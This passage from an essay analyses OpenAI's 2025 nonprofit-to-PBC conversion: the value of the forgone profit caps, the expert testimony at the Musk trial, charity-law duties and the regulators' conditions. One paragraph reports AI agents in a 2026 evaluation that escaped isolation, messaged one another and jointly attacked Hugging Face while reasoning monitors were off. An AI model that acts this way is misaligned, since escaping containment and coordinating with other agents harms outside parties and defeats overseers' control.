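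Before the conversion, Mowshowitz argued that a fair deal would leave the nonprofit with more than half of the company, as Transformer reported. According to Lovely, part of his case was that control alone was worth 20% to 40%. This was a fair point about the December 2024 plan, which would have given control away, but it applies less to a deal in which the nonprofit kept the right to appoint the directors.

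The Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigned against the conversion, gave a much wider range. It wrote that humanity was surrendering "tens or hundreds of billions of dollars" it was already entitled to, and that OpenAI may be "one of the worst financially performing nonprofits in history". Almost any sensible assumptions produce a loss in that range. The remark about performance is less fair, because it compares what the nonprofit has with what it might have had. Few charities have turned $137 million of cash donations into a stake worth $130 billion.

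"Entitled" is also a strong word for the residual profits, because the nonprofit had a right to whatever was left after the capped claims but no assurance that anything would be left. It gave up some of its chance at enormous wealth, which will cost it money only if OpenAI pays out far more than it has ever earned.

The largest figure in the debate comes from the economist Anton Korinek's work on how much AGI could be worth to the world. His estimates run from $1.25 quadrillion to $71 quadrillion, and even the lowest is about eleven times the world's annual output. Lovely reports that Korinek's assumptions about OpenAI's share would make the company worth $30.9 trillion, with less than 1% of it going to Microsoft under the old caps. The simple formula then gives a loss to the nonprofit of more than $22 trillion. (Microsoft's part would go above 1% after seven yearly increases.)

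Mowshowitz, a critic of the conversion, called that valuation "deeply silly", partly because extra profits bring diminishing returns. Lovely responds that OpenAI itself encouraged people to think on this scale. Altman once said that OpenAI might capture "the light cone of all future value in the universe", meaning everything anyone could ever reach, and that no one group of investors should have that.

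I would not use $30.9 trillion as a forecast, and neither critic does. But the caps were meant for this kind of outcome, and even if it is unlikely, it can add to the value of the residual profits. An estimate that leaves it out excludes the case those profits were mainly meant for.

### The experts at the trial

The jury in Musk's lawsuit heard two experts disagree about whether the nonprofit had received a fair deal. Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, thought the nonprofit's share was too small. Its $6.08 billion, he said, was about 2.2% of the $275 billion in capped claims, while Microsoft's $92 billion was 15 times as much. According to Luciano-Adams, he asked whether Microsoft's contribution was really that much more important.

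The comparison leaves out the residual profits, which belonged to the nonprofit alone. If OpenAI had paid out $1 trillion in 2023, the nonprofit would have received 73% of it, not 2.2%. Schizer's percentage describes the nonprofit's position only if OpenAI never earned enough to pay off the caps. That was a real possibility, though, and the escalator made it more likely.

Microsoft did not get a better multiple either, since it had about seven times its money, compared with 100 times for the nonprofit. The weak point is OpenAI's valuation of the nonprofit's intellectual property at $60.8 million. At the same multiple, a valuation of $1 billion would have given the nonprofit a claim of $100 billion, slightly more than Microsoft's.

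John Coates, a Harvard Law School professor whom OpenAI called in reply, said that Schizer was repeatedly mistaken or flatly wrong. He rejected the view that the nonprofit had been treated unfairly in its dealings with the for-profit and Microsoft. He also said that some of Schizer's opinions lacked quantitative analysis and that he could not understand how Schizer had reached one conclusion, according to Local News Matters.

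Coates had a point that a ratio of 15 to 1 may look unfair but doesn't establish what a fair ratio would have been. But the same objection applies to his own side, since Local News Matters reports no valuation from him and OpenAI has not published the one its board relied on. The judge dismissed Musk's claims without setting a price.

If Schizer is right that the 2023 terms had already left the nonprofit with a poor claim, the nonprofit had less to lose in the 2025 conversion. Critics of the conversion can blame OpenAI for both deals, but if they measure the 2025 loss from the generous 2019 terms and then add the 2023 loss, they count the 2023 loss twice.

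### Money before AGI

OpenAI's main defence of the exchange is Taylor's point that the nonprofit gets its money before AGI arrives. Under the old terms, the nonprofit would have waited for OpenAI to pay up to $275 billion to others, while the company was losing billions of dollars a year. A charity that wants to prepare the world for AGI may do more good with $10 billion beforehand than with $100 billion afterwards.

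The shares are also safer than the old terms. Under the invented odds, and with caps that grow for ten years, the shares pay the nonprofit a substantial sum in 50% of cases, while the old terms would have done so in only 20%. Trustees who cannot spread their risk could reasonably accept a lower average payout in exchange for that safety.

The nonprofit had very little to spend before the conversion. The OpenAI Foundation reported net assets of $14 million in its 2024 tax return, so the accounts can hardly have included its residual profits at close to market value. A year later it reported holdings of $167 billion, more than Harvard or the Gates Foundation, according to 凤凰网.

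Most of that wealth is still on paper. The nonprofit gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025. In the eight months to December 2026, ifeng.com reports, it approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million dollars. That is still well under 1% of its holdings. The nonprofit will be able to sell large blocks of shares more easily if OpenAI goes public, but each sale will reduce its part in any later success.

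Timing explains why the nonprofit would exchange some of its residual profits, but not why it exchanged all of them. The $25 billion that Taylor committed was 5% of the company's value at the conversion. The nonprofit could have asked for ordinary shares worth several times that amount and kept a permanent claim on payouts above, say, $5 trillion. Like a very high cap, that claim would have cost the nonprofit little.

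## Judging whether the need for capital served the charity's purpose

OpenAI's residual profits belonged to a charity. Even if dropping the caps helped OpenAI raise money, the charity's directors also had to consider whether the extra capital would do more for the charity's purpose than those profits would have done.

### What the law asks of a charity's directors

A charity's directors must serve the purpose written into its founding documents, whereas an ordinary company's directors can pursue growth for the sake of its shareholders. OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, so a bigger business matters only if it makes that outcome more likely or better.

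In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), Delaware's Supreme Court said that the people who control a charity with a limited purpose have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". A transaction that clearly threatens those goals or assets does not bind the charity, even if directors with no personal stake voted for it. Not for Private Gain quotes the case in its open letter of April 2025.

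Whether the need for capital served the charity's purpose is a separate test from whether OpenAI needed to drop the caps. A charity may sell or swap an asset without proving that it had no alternative. So OpenAI could have acted lawfully even if it was wrong about what investors would accept, as long as the nonprofit got fair value and the exchange advanced its purpose. If the new money only built a larger company, OpenAI could have acted unlawfully despite being right about investors.

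The nonprofit's claim on profits above the caps was an asset to protect, but it was also a way of carrying out the charity's purpose, since OpenAI had meant the caps to spread AGI's value widely. In 2025 the directors gave up much of that claim to strengthen OpenAI's position among the companies building AGI.

### The critics' argument about purpose

The signatories of the April 2025 letter included former OpenAI employees, law professors and the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart, Joseph Stiglitz and Geoffrey Hinton. They argued that OpenAI was confusing its purpose with one way of pursuing it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had drawn the same distinction in 2019, when he said "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". Under the Charter, OpenAI will also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others build safe and beneficial AGI.

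*Not for Private Gain* therefore accepted that competitive advantage might be relevant but denied that it was a sufficient reason to restructure. OpenAI's structure was designed to accept some competitive disadvantages. A rule that puts the mission ahead of profit has an effect only when it reduces someone's profit. OpenAI adopted its safeguards because it expected commercial pressure, so it can hardly cite that pressure as a reason to remove them.

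This is a good argument against dropping a safeguard at the first inconvenience, but it doesn't establish how much inconvenience would justify dropping one. OpenAI's leaders accepted the caps when they thought AGI would take about $10 billion. They did not necessarily agree to keep them however much capital AGI required. A safeguard also stops protecting people if the company it binds becomes irrelevant.

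The critics also relied on OpenAI's commitment in its Charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The commitment doesn't apply just because a rival has more money, and OpenAI could say that no rival qualifies. In their letter, the critics urged the attorneys general to find out whether OpenAI believed that. Not For Private Gain (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had still said little publicly about how it regards the commitment. But the commitment establishes that losing the race could, in some circumstances, be the right way to serve the mission.

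Raising money through uncapped shares makes this commitment harder to honour. Under the old terms, investors agreed in writing that the duty to the Charter came before their returns. People who bought shares at a valuation of $852 billion would lose a great deal if OpenAI stopped competing, and its suppliers would still expect payment for chips and data centres. The attorneys general required OpenAI to keep the Charter as its guiding principles. However, the clause is not in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, so Not For Private Gain argues that it does not legally bind the company.

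Part of the 2025 letter no longer applies, because OpenAI went on to keep nonprofit control. The letter mainly opposed the December 2024 plan to end that control, and the signatories argued that no price could make up for losing it. They compared the plan to a nuclear safety charity selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works. Their argument doesn't extend to the residual profits, which were money and could be replaced by a high enough price.

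### OpenAI's reply

In its letter to California of May 15, 2025, OpenAI answered a similar petition from other critics. Its lawyers quoted a different line of the Charter, which says OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to affect what AGI does to society. Without more money for computing and staff, they argued, OpenAI would fall behind companies that have no charitable mission, and AGI might end up with "a few powerful individuals and entities". They noted that Meta planned to spend as much as $65 billion in 2025 and Google $75 billion.

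This argument has some merit, because a developer that has fallen behind can still publish research and lobby for regulation, but it cannot decide how the most capable systems are tested, priced or released.

The lawyers also denied that private profit is improper in itself. They argued that a charity may let investors and employees earn money if this advances its purpose, citing the Mozilla Foundation, which controls the company behind the Firefox browser. The example supports the general point but not the removal of the caps, because the foundation owns all of the company, so no outside shareholders can collect unlimited profits.

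OpenAI's position also implies a financial argument. A claim on a failing company's profits is worth nothing, so keeping the nonprofit's right to residual profits would have helped nobody if the subsidiary failed.

The invented odds from earlier, which give OpenAI a 50% chance of success, can test this. If OpenAI did equally well either way, the nonprofit could expect $861 billion under the old terms, with caps that grow for ten years, and $359 billion from its new shares. The old terms would have been worth less if keeping the caps had left OpenAI short of capital. If the caps reduced the chance of each successful outcome by the same proportion, the old and new terms would be worth the same to the nonprofit when the overall chance of success under the caps was about 21% (50% × 359 ÷ 861).

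So the nonprofit comes out ahead financially only if keeping the caps would have more than halved OpenAI's chance of success. (This leaves out the warrant, which makes the condition somewhat easier to meet.) Such a large drop is believable if investors would have refused capped terms altogether, but much harder to believe if the caps would only have made capital more expensive.

### Whether humanity is better off with OpenAI in front

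A charity doesn't have to come out ahead financially, because it can spend money on its purpose. Suppose keeping the caps would have cut OpenAI's chance of success from 50% to 40%. On the same assumptions, the conversion cost the nonprofit about $81 billion in today's money and raised OpenAI's chance of success by ten percentage points. For humanity to gain from that trade, OpenAI's success would have to be worth about $815 billion more to the world than the success of whichever developers would otherwise take its place.

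That is less than 1% of one year's world output. Anyone who expects AGI to transform the economy will consider this a low bar if OpenAI is even slightly better for the world than the rivals that would replace it. But if OpenAI is no better, the nonprofit has given up $81 billion for nothing, and if it is worse, helping it succeed adds to the loss. Whether OpenAI is better than its rivals therefore matters more than how much better it is, and OpenAI's case assumes that it is better. This comparison counts a dollar held by the nonprofit as a dollar of benefit, although good grants might achieve more.

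The assumption is most attractive if the alternative is one or two unaccountable companies. But Altman wrote in May 2025 of "many great AGI companies". Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who presided over the Musk trial, said one takeaway was that "there is a lot of competition" in the industry, according to Swift (2026). With many developers at the frontier, the world depends less on any one of them. Anthropic also has a comparable safeguard, a trust that can choose most of its board.

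OpenAI could answer that the priority is for an American company to develop AGI before a Chinese one does. Not for Private Gain anticipated this argument and replied that OpenAI is not the only American organisation at the frontier. If the aim is to keep America ahead, a charity could lend its computing power and staff to another American developer.

In 2025, critics argued that OpenAI might be better than its rivals because it was a nonprofit with a duty to put humanity first, a distinction the December plan would have removed. OpenAI can now make the same argument for itself, because it kept nonprofit control. But the profit caps and the nonprofit's right to govern AGI once OpenAI built it also set OpenAI apart from its rivals, and Not For Private Gain lists both as lost. OpenAI secured its place at the front partly by becoming more like the companies it had warned California about, so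 that place is worth less to the charity.

OpenAI's conduct provides mixed evidence about whether the nonprofit controls the for-profit. On the day after the conversion closed, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, calling the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit. But in May 2026, Zico Kolter testified that the Safety and Security Committee had twice formally requested delays to models and had caused other delays by asking for more information, and that the for-profit had not resisted. Not For Private Gain found this encouraging, though OpenAI has not explained when or why the committee stepped in.

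The worst evidence comes from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were exchanging messages, and around 700 joined the attack. On June 27, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The systems that monitor agents' reasoning were not running on those tests. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

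Not For Private Gain, which compiled this account, opposes the conversion. It acknowledges that models from Anthropic and Meta had also got into other organisations' systems, though it considers OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious. The record shows that a company under a charity's control can make grave safety mistakes, but not that the developers who would have replaced OpenAI are safer.

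Extra capital may also give OpenAI less of a lead than it appears to. OpenAI cited Google's and Meta's spending as a reason to raise more, and those companies can cite OpenAI's. If each responds to the others, they all spend more and none gains much of a lead, but the nonprofit has still given up its profits. OpenAI's Charter expresses concern about a race late in AGI development that leaves no time for safety precautions.

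None of this proves the premise false. But the directors had a duty to the charity's purpose, so the burden was on them to show that OpenAI's lead was good for humanity and worth what the charity gave up for it. In a letter to California, their lawyers assert that rivals without a charitable mission are a danger, but they don't compare OpenAI's conduct with that of any particular rival.

### What the attorneys general decided

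Delaware and California had the power to challenge the conversion on the public's behalf, and both chose not to. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, Attorney General Kathy Jennings had three aims in her review: to put the safety mission before the public benefit corporation's financial interests, to keep the nonprofit in control, and to get the nonprofit fair treatment in both money and access to OpenAI's technology. She hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to analyse the deal.

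The two attorneys general obtained largely the same commitments. Here are the main ones, with Not For Private Gain's view of how well OpenAI was keeping them.

| Condition | Critics' assessment in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| The nonprofit alone appoints the PBC's directors | Compliant |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Potentially noncompliant, because of the Hugging Face attack and other incidents |
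| The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a model's release | Compliant |
| The PBC gives the nonprofit staff, research and technology free of charge | Potentially noncompliant, with no sign of staff dedicated to oversight |
| A second director sits only on the nonprofit's board by late October 2026 | Nobody appointed yet |
| The PBC reports publicly each year on progress towards the mission | First report not yet published |

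Neither attorney general publicly found that OpenAI had to remove the caps. Jennings's announcement doesn't mention the caps. None of the 28 numbered paragraphs in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) deals with profit caps or with whether OpenAI could have raised money under them.

Bonta agreed not to object "in reliance on" OpenAI's statements, including that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. In another paragraph he adds that he is relying "expressly and solely" on what OpenAI told him, so his agreement is weak evidence about the value of the residual profits. Delaware's agreement is stronger evidence, because Jennings had her own financial adviser, Moelis, and had made fair treatment one of her aims. If Moelis had told her that the nonprofit was receiving far less than those profits were worth, she would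 have had strong grounds to object.

But an attorney general who declines to sue does not necessarily endorse the company's reasons. Jennings and Bonta had to decide whether the final deal was acceptable, which did not require them to find it necessary. They may also have preferred firm commitments on safety to years of litigation that they might lose. Bonta can still return to the matter, because his agreement depends on the accuracy of what OpenAI told him and waives none of his rights.

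### What the Musk verdict left open

Musk's lawsuit was the best chance of a court ruling on whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. In January 2026 Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to throw out his claim for breach of charitable trust, though she called the evidence unclear, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. The Decoder (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyers argued at the trial that the restructuring was necessary to compete with Google DeepMind.

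The jury never reached that argument. On May 18, 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, its nine members unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury's role was advisory and that the judge accepted its finding the same day. She dismissed his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as "untimely". Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that the jurors also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI commit the alleged breach, or whether Musk's own attempts to hire away OpenAI's staff should count against him.

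The verdict does not establish that the conversion served the charity's purpose, or that Musk proved his case and lost on a technicality.

A ruling on the merits might not have answered the question about the caps either. Musk was suing as a donor who had given $38 million and believed OpenAI had broken its promises. OpenAI (2026) noted in a pretrial filing that the court had dismissed three claims he brought for the nonprofit's benefit because he had no standing to seek remedies on its behalf. California had also refused him permission to sue in the state's name. That left the attorneys general as the obvious people to argue that the nonprofit had given up too much, but they had already agreed not to object.

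According to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, Musk said after the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. His lawyers were also considering a second phase of the case, on antitrust claims. Fortune (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers suggested an appeal would be difficult because the date by which Musk should have sued was a question of fact, and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. Appeals courts rarely overturn such findings. Even if Musk won the appeal, the court would most likely send the case back for another hearing, where the main issue would be what OpenAI had promised its donors. The judge could decide that without considering whether investors would have accepted a cap.
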